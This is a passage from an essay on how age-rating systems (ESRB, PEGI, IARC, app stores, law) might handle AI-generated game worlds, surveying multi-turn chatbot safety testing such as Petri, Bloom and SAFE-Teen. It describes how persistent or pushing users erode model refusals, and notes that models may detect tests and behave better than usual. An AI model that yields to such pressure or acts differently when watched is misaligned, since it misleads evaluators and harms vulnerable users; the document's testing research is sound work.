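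Nobody could have watched every combination. Outcyders' *Parent's Guide* to a later game in the series, *Scribblenauts Showdown*, says the game's dictionary recognises about 35,000 words. Those words make more than 600 million pairs, and a player can put more than two things in a scene.

ESRB's summary gets around this by describing how the game draws violence in general. The animations are minimal and usually come with popping, musical sounds, star-shaped flashes or small puffs of smoke. Even "vomit" produces only a beige lump. If every attack uses the same small stock of effects, a rater who has seen the homicidal house attack has a good idea of how other attacks would look.

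This limits how nasty a combination can look, but players can still give it an offensive meaning. Outcyders' *Parent's Guide* to *Scribblenauts Unlimited* says that the game refuses offensive words, but warns that players can still make unsavoury things by combining permitted objects. A generated world lacks even the limit on appearance, because the model can draw a murderous house in any style and in as much detail as its training allows.

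The reasoning behind ESRB's video fits on one line:

severity of any scene in the game ≤ severity of the worst scene in the sample

ESRB raters can rate a game from a sample of its content as long as the sample includes the worst scene in the game. They don't have to watch the rest, and they don't need a player model to estimate how likely players are to reach any particular place.

The publisher can supply that scene because its own staff made everything on the disc. There may be a lot of content, but it is finite and stays the same between the rating and the sale. The San Andreas submission left out the worst scene, and the Oblivion submission apparently contained a milder one in its place. ESRB could correct both ratings once it had seen the missing material, because every copy of a given version had the same content.

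Raters also watch typical play, partly because a worst scene can't show how often something happens. Repetition can change a rating. In Australia, for example, strong and realistic violence fits the MA 15+ category only if it is not frequent or unduly repetitive. Some problems, such as stereotyping, may have no worst scene. In the fantasy town where nearly all the thieves have dark skin, raters would see nothing wrong in a clip of one thief. Vance told Game Developer that sexual and racial stereotyping had led to internal debate about how to handle it.

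### Who checks the publisher?

ESRB depends on publishers to tell it the truth, and critics attacked this reliance after Hot Coffee. At a hearing in June 2006, recorded in House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Violent and Explicit Video Games* (2006), the chairman, Cliff Stearns, called for harsher penalties for hidden content. Vance replied that fines of up to $1 million, on top of the cost of a recall, would strongly discourage publishers from hiding content. GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB promises heavy fines for publisher nondisclosure* suggested that penalties after a game had shipped might be "too little too late". That September, Senator Sam Brownback introduced a bill that would have required ESRB to have hands-on time with the full content of each game, but it failed.

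Fines give a publisher a reason to disclose content it knows about, but they do much less to prevent an honest misjudgement, which is what Bethesda's account describes. Disclosure can also fail on a much simpler question than how gory a wound looks. Since 2020, ESRB and PEGI have had a label for games that sell random items, such as loot boxes, whose contents buyers learn only after paying. A publisher surely knows whether its game sells such items, but *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found companies' compliance with the label unsatisfactory.

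The other common complaint is that the industry is rating itself. Its trade association founded ESRB, publishers pay fees for ratings, and publishers and retailers sit on the appeals board. ESRB answers that its raters aren't allowed to have ties to the industry and that it keeps their names secret, even from publishers. ESRB's *Our History* also quotes the FTC as saying that ESRB has "the strongest self-regulatory code". Having a government rate games instead wouldn't remove the dependence on disclosure, since Australia's classifiers also rely on distributors to point out contentious material.

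Some critics thought ESRB's labels left too much out. According to Vance's testimony, two Harvard researchers, Kimberly Thompson and Kevin Haninger, found that 62 percent of the play in *Pac-Man* was violent by their definition. Vance replied that the public sees the game very differently, and that the labels were never meant to list everything in a game. Most people would agree with ESRB about *Pac-Man*. An automated judge that counts every instance of one character eating another as violence would flag a great deal that parents don't mind.

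ESRB's main evidence that its judgements are sound comes from surveys it commissions. A polling firm shows parents clips from rated games and asks what rating they would give. In the survey Vance cited, parents found ESRB's rating "about right" 82 percent of the time and "too strict" another 5 percent. This is decent evidence that raters and parents judge the same footage similarly, but it can't show whether the raters saw the right footage. A parent who watched clips from San Andreas in early 2005 would have had no reason to object to its M rating.

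## Can an age rating cover content that does not exist until someone plays?

The makers of San Andreas could have shown ESRB the undisclosed sex scene because it was on the disc, but no publisher can submit footage of conversations that players haven't had yet. ESRB has had this problem since games went online, and in 1997 it introduced a printed warning, which according to Gamicus, a games wiki, read "Game Experience May Change During Online Play". ESRB used the notice to tell buyers that it had not rated the chat, maps and costumes that players created, and couldn't effectively rate how players behaved towards one another.

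In 2012 ESRB added Interactive Elements, short notices beside the rating on digital games. According to ESA, the game industry's trade association, one of these notices, "Users Interact", means that players can talk by voice or text or share things they have made. ESRB says boxed games have carried the notices too since 2018. The notices don't affect the age category. If a game rated E for Everyone carries "Users Interact", its own content suits everyone, but what other players say or share may not.

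A publisher can fairly say it didn't write what strangers type. In a generated world, though, the developer's own model produces the unrated speech, so a notice saying that this speech is unrated would excuse the developer from responsibility for its own product.

### Rating by questionnaire

In Axios' *Video game ratings chief reflects on her wild, 20-year ride*, Patricia Vance says ESRB assigned slightly under 1,300 ratings in 2002 and slightly under 320,000 in the twelve months to October 2022. At the later rate, ESRB assigned as many ratings in about a day and a half as it had in all of 2002. Raters who watched videos could not keep up, so ESRB and its foreign counterparts set up the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which rates digital games and apps by questionnaire.

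A developer fills in one questionnaire when publishing on a participating store. Software turns the answers into a separate rating for each region, because regional rating boards weigh the same content differently, and the store displays the local rating. According to IARC, the boards then monitor ratings and correct mistakes, and the developer can reuse the certificate on other participating stores. Epic Games' *IARC Overview and FAQs in Fortnite Creative* says the questionnaire can take less than five minutes if there is little to declare, and perhaps ten to fifteen if there is more. The rating usually appears at once.

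By mid-2026 the system had rated more than 19 million games and apps from over 3 million developers, according to IARC. The total covers all participating boards since 2014, so it isn't comparable with ESRB's annual figure, but it averages roughly 1.5 million a year.

Staff at PEGI's Dutch and British administrators still play console games before issuing a final rating, according to notes of a June 2026 PEGI briefing published by Better Internet for Kids (2026). No such staff could play everything that goes through IARC.

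Penalties also differ between boxed and digital games. ESRB can fine the publisher of a boxed game, although Axios reports that it has never had to use the million-dollar fine. For digital games, ESRB counts correcting the rating quickly as enforcement. That works well once somebody has noticed the mistake, but the developer of a generated world can answer every rating question honestly without knowing what its model will generate.

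### Stores inside games

Roblox and Fortnite let users publish their own games inside a larger one. PEGI (2026) counts tens of thousands of games in console stores, hundreds of thousands in mobile stores, and several million in stores of user-made games.

The boards first tried to rate each platform as a whole. ESRB gives Roblox a Teen rating with the descriptor "Diverse Content: Discretion Advised". Garrity (2025), in *Level Up with ESRB*, explains that the descriptor is a signal for parents to look more closely, because some games on Roblox suit an older audience. PEGI used to rate Roblox 7 and Fortnite 12, but has replaced both numbers with an exclamation mark that means "parental guidance recommended". PEGI's *What do the labels mean?* lists Facebook, Twitter and YouTube as typical products with that label.

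PEGI's explanation for Fortnite, that some apps lack "predefined content that can be classified and examined beforehand", also applies to generated worlds. The exclamation mark would be an accurate label for a generated world, but it gives parents little information beyond the advice to look for themselves. A parent who looks at a generated world for ten minutes will see content that the child may never encounter.

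Each user-made game in Fortnite, which Epic calls an island, now needs its own IARC rating in addition to the rating for Fortnite itself. Epic won't publish islands rated above Teen in North America or PEGI 12 in Europe. It reviews each submission, and the rating boards check some islands later. Parents can block all islands above a chosen rating.

Roblox has so far used its own form for content ratings. Roblox's *Content maturity and compliance* tells creators to answer for the most extreme content players can encounter. ESRB applies the same rule to boxed games. In April 2026, Roblox (2026) said it would start moving to IARC ratings later in the year.

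Both forms distinguish the developer's content from users' content, and generated worlds blur that distinction. Several IARC questions exclude user-generated content, and Epic has to tell creators that their islands don't count as user-generated, even though users made them. Roblox's labels also leave out the clothes and accessories that players bring with them. When a player types "a spider in the bath" and a model draws it, the developer could call the spider user-generated, but then the rating may cover almost nothing that the player sees. It would be more sensible to treat the request as the user's and the picture as the developer's.

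Roblox comes close to covering content generated during play with an age rating. Its *Games with Generative AI* requires AI output to fit the rating of the game around it. Users face no penalty if an innocent request to Roblox's own AI tools produces a prohibited result, whereas some AI Dungeon players have been penalized for results they didn't ask for.

Roblox also rates some AI features by how they work. Having AI in a game doesn't by itself change the label, but the game is for adults only if its main purpose is to interact continuously with an AI bot or character, with no time limit. The same applies if the AI remembers a user from one session to the next, even if players can talk to it for only a few minutes at a time. These criteria depend only on how long a relationship can build up, so nobody has to predict what the character will say. That is reasonable for harm that accumulates,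 but it doesn't help with harm that can happen after one question, as the Vader slur did.

Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* restricts the roles that AI characters can play. Creators may not make a character that gives medical or mental health guidance or acts as a romantic partner, and each character must suit the island's rating.

Another approach is to let older people play first. Before a new game reaches children, Roblox analyses how users aged 16 and over interact with it and watches for reports. This gives evidence about real play, which a questionnaire cannot. This approach would be less informative for a generated world, because the next user gets different scenes and a ten-year-old may not ask for the same things as a twenty-year-old. It also depends on knowing users' ages. Roblox told Britain's regulator that its facial age checks are off by 1.4 years on average for under-18s.

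### PEGI starts to rate what a game does

In March 2026, PEGI announced that games with certain features would receive a minimum age rating, even if their images were harmless. The rules took effect on 1 June for newly submitted games. The law firm Bird & Bird gives the fullest account of them.

| Feature | Minimum rating | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Offers limited by time or quantity, such as a paid set of rewards with a countdown | 12 | Drops to 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on |
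| Paid random items, such as loot boxes and card packs | 16 | Can rise to 18, for example in social casino games |
| Tradeable blockchain items that players need in order to play | 18 | |
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 | Rises to 12 if players who stay away lose content or progress |
| Chat between players with no restrictions at all | 18 | Doesn't apply if players can block or report each other |

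The first row matters most for generated worlds because it shows that a safeguard can lower a game's age rating. If two games sell the same countdown offer, the one with spending turned off by default can be rated 7 while the other is rated 12.

PEGI is gradually adding the criteria to version 11 of the IARC questionnaire, and until that is complete its administrators may adjust ratings by hand. In October it also began to re-rate games already on sale, whose ratings could rise without any change to the games themselves. VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) quotes Connor Hinde, the British administrator's policy manager, as saying that existing digital-only games with paid random items would go from 3, 7 or 12 to 16. *Mario Kart Tour* was among the first games re-rated.

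Germany's USK had been rating such features since 2023, after a change in the country's youth protection law. Its managing director, Elisabeth Secker, says about 30 percent of the games submitted since then met at least one new criterion, and around a third of those, or about one in ten of all games submitted, got a higher rating as a result.

ESRB has declined to follow PEGI. TechSpot reports that ESRB wants to keep content ratings separate from information about online features, because mixing them might confuse parents. It considers its existing label for loot boxes sufficient and has no plans to highlight daily quests. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, PEGI concluded that these features belong in the rating rather than in a note beside it, because they affect whether a game suits a child. PEGI also admits that it wants to head off pressure from regulators.

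Because of this disagreement, EA's football games are rated E for Everyone in the United States, 12 in Germany and 16 under PEGI. ESRB has a point, because a 16 on a football game might lead a parent to expect violence. PEGI partly addresses this by printing "Paid random items" next to the number. But ESRB's argument depends on being able to separate a game's features from its content. That is possible with a loot box, which has the same effect on a child's spending whatever pictures surround it. In a generated world, a feature such as free conversation with characters also produces the content, so a board that left it out of the rating would have very little left to rate.

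PEGI's list doesn't yet cover characters that improvise. RPC's *PEGI updates age ratings and interactive risk criteria for video games* (2026) makes clear that the rule on chat concerns communication between players, so a world with one human and a hundred such characters would not trigger it. A daily login bonus, however, would give the same world a rating of at least 7.

No rating board appears to have published a method for rating generated worlds. IARC's public description of its interactive notices covers purchases, contact with other users, location sharing and internet access, but not content that a model generates during play.

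### What the app stores ask

Google Play uses IARC ratings and has a separate policy, *AI-Generated Content*, for apps that generate text, images or video from users' prompts. These apps must prevent prohibited material, such as content that facilitates child abuse, and let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google says developers should use those reports to improve their filters. Reporting helps when a user recognises harm and bothers to flag it, but a young child may do neither.

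Apple has its own age ratings, which it revised in 2025. According to MacRumors' *Apple Overhauls App Store Age Ratings*, the revision added tiers for 13, 16 and 18 and mandatory questions on subjects including an app's capabilities and in-app controls. Developers who had not answered by 31 January 2026 could no longer submit updates. According to C# Corner's *Apple Introduces Refined Age Ratings for App Store*, Apple wants developers to consider what chatbots and AI assistants might produce, even in apps that otherwise look harmless.

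Steam, the largest store for PC games, doesn't use PEGI either. Its owner, Valve, announced in January 2024 that developers must disclose AI content that a game generates while it runs, and must describe the guardrails that stop the game from generating illegal content. Of the stores' questions, this is the closest to what a tester would want to know. But legal content can still be unsuitable for children, and a developer can describe guardrails without testing whether they work.

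### What the law requires

According to VGC, shops can't legally sell a PEGI 16 game to a child under 16 in the UK or in other European countries that have written PEGI into law.

Laws on online services go further, but they mostly deal with material that users pass to one another. If children are likely to use a service, Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, requires it to assess the risks to them and protect them from pornography, encouragement of self-harm and other harmful content. These duties apply to services where one user can encounter what another has generated or shared. Ofcom, the regulator, confirmed in November 2024 that the Act covers AI-generated material that users share. A child alone in a generated world sees only what the model makes for that child, so many of the duties may not apply. Services that generate pornography must still check ages. In February 2026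 the government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves a similar gap. Online platforms open to minors must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, but the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' material to the public. The EU's AI Act can apply even if nobody shares anything. It bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Neither law sets out how to test a world for violent or sexual scenes. The European Commission has also proposed an EU Kids Act and sought comments on it until 26 November, according to *Paid Random Items* (Steininger, 2026).

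Australia has rules aimed more directly at conversation with AI. Industry codes registered by its online safety regulator in September 2025 have, since March 2026, required providers of companion chatbots to protect children from sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. It is less clear whether a character who talks with players in a generated world counts as a companion chatbot.

### Rating one imagined app

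Suppose a small developer submits Tidepool, an app for children aged ten and over. The user types a description, explores the resulting world for three minutes, talks to its characters and types in changes. Nobody else can enter the world, users can't upload photos, and the app saves nothing between sessions. A filter checks every typed change, every spoken line and the frames on screen.

The developer reaches a question about whether the game contains realistic blood. If she answers based on the worst the model could generate, she has to say yes, both here and for nearly every other subject on the form. Every world built on a capable model would then get an adult rating, and parents could not use the rating to identify apps with good safeguards. If she answers based on what her policy allows, she can say no, but that is true only as long as the filter works.

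She could declare functions and safeguards instead:

| Declaration | What a board could verify | What a parent would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can enter | Yes, by using the app and checking its network features | Strangers can't reach the child there |
| No photo uploads | Yes, by using the app | The child can't turn a classmate's photo into a character |
| Sessions end after three minutes and leave no memory | The timer easily, the memory only with access to the developer's systems | No character will get to know the child over weeks |
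| Characters improvise their speech | Yes, by talking to them | Nobody has read the lines in advance |
| A filter checks everything | That it exists, and that it blocks some obvious requests | The developer is trying, but not how often the filter fails |

A parent would learn more from the first four rows than from an exclamation mark. A board could check most of them in an afternoon, and they would stay true whatever the user typed. Some would also fit existing rules. For example, Tidepool's time limit and lack of memory probably keep it out of Roblox's adults-only category, but it would risk entering that category if the developer removed the limit or added memory.

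The filter is harder to rate. When PEGI lowers a rating because spending is off by default, it relies on a setting that is either on or off, but a filter has an error rate. A developer could tick "yes" for a filter that stops 99 of every 100 prohibited scenes or for one that stops 60. Even a simple promise can fail. *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reports that Australia's regulator found in August that adults could still contact children on Roblox, after years of pledges to prevent it.

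A description of a function can also be too broad to serve as a warning. In the street with the red coat, the user only walked, ran and typed changes to the lighting and the crowd. "Users can type changes to the world" accurately describes both that session and one in which a child adds a rainbow.

The last row would mean something only if the developer submitted test results with the form, including which sequences of actions she tried and how many produced something prohibited. The board would need to repeat some of those tests itself, or it would again be relying on the publisher's word. It would also need to know which model she tested. Epic requires creators to retake the questionnaire only if an update changes their answers. If Tidepool's developer replaced the model with a more capable one, all five of her declarations could remain true, but the test results would be for the old model.

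## What have multi-turn tests of language models shown about harm over a sequence?

Chatbot testers already run the kind of test that Tidepool's developer would need, but with conversations instead of generated worlds. A conversation is a trajectory in which each action is a message, and a message and its reply make up a turn. Text is inexpensive to generate and easy to store, so researchers have run tens of thousands of conversations, and some have compared the results with those of single-output tests.

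### Three ways to play the user

The simplest method is to write all the user's messages in advance. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), an audit of age gating (whether a service notices and blocks children), used fixed scripts on the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity. The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling mistakes. Some messages stated the child's age, while others hinted at it by mentioning a cartoon or a school topic. A program typed in each message and then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age. Including some teenage and adult scripts for comparison, the audit ran 1,050 chats with 4,890 turns and took 86 hours.

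The researchers tried each hint alone in a new chat and also as one of six in the same chat. After a single hint, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 in 19 percent of cases. After all six, they did so in 42 percent. The gain was largest for the imagined nine-year-olds (from 6 to 47 percent) and tiny for the eleven-year-olds (from 3 to 7 percent). Asking for a guess after every message may have helped, since it told the chatbot to look for clues, and real children don't usually do that. None of the five blocked a child, even one who had typed "i am 9 years old", although their providers' policies bar children under 13. (Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises.)

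A fixed script gives every chatbot the same messages, so it suits comparisons between products and repeat tests after an update. But it can't adapt when a reply is worth following up or when the next message no longer makes sense. In a generated world, scripted instructions would quickly stop making sense. For example, "turn left after the bus stop" would send the player into a wall if the model had drawn the side street on the right.

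Scripts can also make timing look more informative than it is. Kaun (2026), of the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a test in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT for two hours, working from a list of 20 questions. The results give the minute at which each kind of harmful reply appeared, from the 2nd to the 72nd. But the researchers chose when to ask each question, so a harmful reply may have appeared late only because they asked the question late.

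The second method is to have a language model play the user. The tester gives the model a character and a goal, and it writes each message in response to the chatbot's last one, so it can follow the conversation in any direction. But the method covers only the characters and situations the tester thought of, and the model may not behave as real users do.

In the third method, an automated auditor also plans the situation. The best-known example is Petri, an open-source tool that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to investigate. The auditor, itself a language model, invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the chatbot tries to use. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try another. A judge model scores each finished transcript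 on several scales and picks out the worst for people to read. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

An auditor can find failures that nobody thought to script, but its scores are a poor measure of how often users would encounter them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour.

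Anthropic's companion tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows a behaviour that researchers already know about (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). The researcher describes the behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios that might bring it out, runs each one without rolling the conversation back, and reports the share in which the judge rates the behaviour at 7 or more out of 10. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of behaviour and model. The result is a proper frequency, but only among scenarios that an AI wrote to provoke the behaviour.

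*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. The version released at the same time includes Bloom and, according to Anthropic, lets users change the auditor and the target separately. That might make it easier to test a text adventure, for example, instead of a chatbot.

### One conversation, several teenagers

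*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to test how much a chatbot's safety depends on what the user does. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17 who turn to a chatbot for help, mostly with their mental health. A language model played the teenager for up to 20 turns. At certain points, such as when the chatbot refused a request, the program copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply. The teenager accepted the refusal in one copy, rephrased the request in another, and applied emotional pressure in a third. The copies were identical up to that point, so any consistent difference afterwards came from the teenager's reply.

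The study covered 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations. When the teenager pushed back on a limit, failures on helping with substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points, and failures on diagnosing mental health conditions rose by 11.8 points. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. How openly the teenager described the problem had less effect.

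Those figures come from the half of the conversations in which the chatbot had no special instructions. In the other half, the researchers told it that the user was a teenager and explained how to keep teenagers safe. The overall failure rate was 43.3 percent without these instructions and 24.9 percent with them. A chatbot counted as failing a scenario if it failed in any copy of it, so both rates are higher than the rate for a typical conversation. With the instructions, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent.

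The instructions apparently worked better on behaviour that could be named in them than on clues the chatbot had to notice itself. If generated worlds respond in the same way, a rule against stalking might stop a user who types "follow that woman" but have no effect in the street with the red coat, where nobody types such a command.

### Longer is usually worse

A user who persists over several turns can weaken a model's refusals. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that the share of safe replies from three openly released models fell from 85–100 percent on the first turn to 38–61 percent by turn 11 and 15–44 percent by turn 101. They used only two harmful prompts, so other prompts could easily give different figures, but the direction of the change matches larger tests. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification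 in LLM Interactions* (2026) gave three models the same harmful objectives in one message and over a conversation, and all three did much worse in conversation.

Models can become less safe within a few turns. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. A tester with a small budget might therefore learn more about this kind of failure from many three-turn conversations than from a few very long ones.

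Single-turn results partly predict how models behave in conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored the same models on isolated requests and on conversations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked third on single requests and eighth in conversation, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. A developer who used the single-request ranking to choose a model for a children's app could get one that is considerably less safe in conversation than expected.

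Averages also hide large differences between conversations. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to simulate 30 kinds of vulnerable user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, and each conversation lasted up to ten turns.

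Ratings of concern rose on average as the conversations went on, but some conversations stayed safe throughout. Others deteriorated gradually, went wrong soon after the first turn, or got worse and then recovered. The average rise may be exaggerated because the auditor was trying to provoke a failure and stopped once it judged that it had one, so conversations that went wrong tended to end on a concerning reply. The auditor's persistence can't fully explain the results, however, since simulated users without a vulnerability got less concerning replies even when they had the same six aims.

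Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. In a generated world, every frame becomes an input to later ones, so an early correction might help there too.

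More turns can also give a model time to correct itself. Gupta and colleagues measured how often models favour their own work when judging between several options. The bias tended to be weaker in multi-turn conversations, because the model could take back its first answer.

### A hazard that is gone by the end

A tester who read only the last turn would pass a conversation that went wrong and then recovered. *IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, describes the same problem in tests of household agents, AI models that plan a robot's actions in a simulated home. In one example, the agent has to serve an apple on a plate, but the plate is stained. The agent puts the apple on the plate and then wipes the stains away. The result is an apple on a clean plate, just as if the agent had wiped the plate first, so a tester who checked only the final state wouldn't know that the apple had been sitting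 in the dirt.

IS-Bench therefore specifies when each safety condition must be met. Some conditions must be met before a risky step, as with the stains and the apple. Others require the agent to do something afterwards, such as turning off the stove when it has finished cooking. The benchmark has 161 tasks with 388 risks, and about a quarter of the risks must be dealt with before the risky step.

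GPT-4o, now an old model, completed 81.3 percent of the tasks but only 33.8 percent safely. It met 81.5 percent of the "after" conditions that came up but only 16.7 percent of the "before" conditions, which require precautions. A final check would catch a stove left on but could easily miss a skipped precaution if the agent's later actions hid the omission. When Lu and colleagues told the agent which conditions to satisfy, it met 94.1 percent of the "before" conditions, so its main difficulty was recognising the risk in time.

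The user of a generated world can also remove the visible signs of harm before the session ends. For example, a user might type "the crowd turns on the shopkeeper", watch what happens, and then type "everyone goes home". The last frame shows an empty market square, but the user has already seen the attack. A trajectory test therefore has to check the steps as they happen as well as the session as a whole.

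IS-Bench can run its checks automatically because the simulator records whether the plate is stained, but a video world usually keeps no such record.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Most of these results depend on a language model's imitation of a person. The best evidence for this method comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 real conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on maths problems or documents. A language model then played the same people. When it was given only basic information about the task, the simulated users were wordy and polite. Ratings of the assistants from these simulated conversations correlated with real users' ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each person's knowledge or preferences and writing habits raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, at under 3 percent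 of the cost of using people.

However, those profiles came from real conversations, which a developer doesn't have before launch. A company could reuse profiles from an earlier product, but people who type questions to a maths tutor may behave quite differently in a world where they can walk around and move objects.

Clinicians have also found simulated patients believable. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate 488 exchanges. They thought 44 percent read as genuine, 36 percent were broadly plausible, and only 1 percent were clearly artificial. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians gave the chosen teenage simulator 12 ratings, seven "very realistic" and five "mostly realistic". No teenagers checked it, although they would probably be the first to notice unrealistic texting.

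*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared simulated customers with real people. The study had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks where a language model normally plays that role, and scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched these people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people matched one another at 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their details at once and seldom complained about mistakes, so the service agent succeeded more often with them than with people. Using a more capable model didn't reliably make the simulated customer more realistic.

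Both sets of findings can be true, because each conversation may look real even when the whole collection does not. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) criticizes studies that show raters one dialogue at a time for missing this, and instead compares simulated users as a group with 1,000 real dialogues from 16 kinds of chatbot use. If 500 simulated players all admired the bread in the generated bakery, a rater who saw only one of them would find that player convincing and miss the repetition.

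The errors also tend to make the product look safer than it is. SAFE-Teen found that chatbots fail more often when users push back, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users rarely push back over mistakes unless made to. A tester who doesn't specify the user's behaviour will therefore probably see too few failures. Mock and colleagues avoided this by assigning the pushback to one copy of each conversation.

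At the other extreme, a tester can simulate only hostile users. In *HEV Generative Sandbox*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran several types of user against the same models and found that total risk was 4.3 times as high with hostile users as with a baseline group that had every safeguard in place. A failure rate therefore means little without a description of the simulated users. It is very important that they be typical when the test is meant to estimate how many people will take a harmful path. This matters much less when the test is only meant to find such paths, as long as a real person could do the same things.

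A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied how well transcripts of Petri's coding audits pass for real use. Their measure of this rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent when they gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, models remarked less often that they were in a test, but some also overlooked the temptations built into the scenarios.

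A video model that receives only frames and key presses has little information about its situation, so it seems less likely to recognise a test. The language model that plans complicated changes in Genie 4 might recognise one more easily.

### What carries over to a generated world

Testers of generated worlds need simulated players that react to what is on the screen, because a fixed script can't find the red coat if it has moved.

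Testers of interactive worlds can also borrow the practice of scoring the whole session with notes on each step. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge labels each turn of a 20-turn conversation for how much danger the user is in, whether the chatbot has recognised it, and what the chatbot did in response. In a street scene where the user pursues a pedestrian, a judge could note after each action how close the user is to the pedestrian, whether the system has detected the pursuit, and whether it did anything to stop it.

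Copying a session and continuing it in two ways would also be useful. A tester could save the street scene after the third action, have the user go home in one copy and start running in the other, and compare what happens to the pedestrian. For a chatbot, this only requires copying the text, but for a generated world the tester has to save the prompt, the actions and whatever frames the model still has in memory. The developer can presumably do that, but someone using the finished app can't. Since the model samples each frame at random, the tester would also have to run each version many times before attributing a difference to the user's actions.

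A chatbot waits for the next message, but Genie 3 keeps producing frames, so 24 go by if a simulated player takes one second to decide what to do. The developer could pause the world while the simulated player decides, but real users don't get that pause and may act more hastily.

The session also has no obvious dividing points. A user can hold a key for any length of time and rotate the camera by any angle, so "the eleventh turn" of a conversation has no direct equivalent. Testers could count events instead, such as entering a room, meeting a character or typing a change.

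The findings about refusals apply only to part of what users do. A model can refuse a typed change or a question to a character, and it would be surprising if persistence never overcame such a refusal. But there is no reason for a world model to refuse a press of the walking key, and most of the street session consists of movement, about which the chatbot studies provide little evidence.

Testing interactive worlds also produces far more material than testing chats. A 20-turn chat amounts to a few thousand words, while a minute of Genie 3 contains 1,440 frames. Running as many one-minute sessions as SAFE-Teen had conversations would produce 543 hours of video, or about 47 million frames. Tidepool's three-minute sessions would triple that.

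It therefore makes sense to do as much testing as possible in text. Testers of text adventures can use these methods almost unchanged. If the language model behind Tidepool's characters can run by itself, the developer could put it through thousands of simulated conversations without generating any images, and save the expensive video sessions for sequences that depend on movement and images. She would still need some sessions with everything running together, because a line like "I know where you live" can be friendly from a neighbour handing over a lost parcel but threatening from a stranger standing in the doorway.

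## How do you judge a whole session, and do existing benchmarks do it?

A judge's verdict depends partly on how much the judge sees. For example, a judge who reads only the line "I know where you live" can't tell whether a neighbour or a stranger said it. A tester can show the judge a single frame, a clip of a few seconds, a whole session, or one user's history over many sessions.

### One boy, four verdicts

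Suppose a user spends three minutes in a world set in a school canteen. At one point a boy is lying on the floor with red all over his shirt.

| Unit | What the judge receives | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One picture of the boy on the floor | Fails, for blood |
| Clip | The ten seconds around it, in which he falls and lands in a plate of spaghetti | Passes, as slapstick |
| Session | All three minutes and the user's actions. The user has tripped the same boy five times and typed "everyone laughs at him" | Fails, for bullying |
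| History | Nine sessions from the same week. In each one the user gave the boy the same first name and surname | Fails, and the boy may be a real child |

The history also changes what the developer should do. If this happened once, ending the session might be enough, but after nine sessions about a named child, a person should review the account.

Judging by frames is the simplest method, and *TrajShield* (2026), a proposed defence for text-to-video models, writes it as a formula:

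risk of the video = the highest score of any frame, where a frame scores 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't

*TrajShield* uses this formula only for harm foreseeable from the prompt. It puts harm that appears only as the video unfolds in a separate category. The street with the red coat would belong in that category, since none of its frames fails.

The formula also produces false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless frame in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will fail about 13 percent of harmless one-minute Genie 3 sessions, which have 1,440 frames each. At 60 frames per second, it would fail almost every harmless hour-long session. The true figures would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so real mistakes tend to cluster. But a frame judge still gets less reliable as sessions get longer, even if the content stays the same.

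If a session is split into clips that each start where the last one ended, a fall can begin in one clip and end in the next, so neither clip's judge sees all of it. If ten-second clips instead start every five seconds, any event that lasts up to five seconds will appear in full in at least one clip, but there will be twice as much video to judge.

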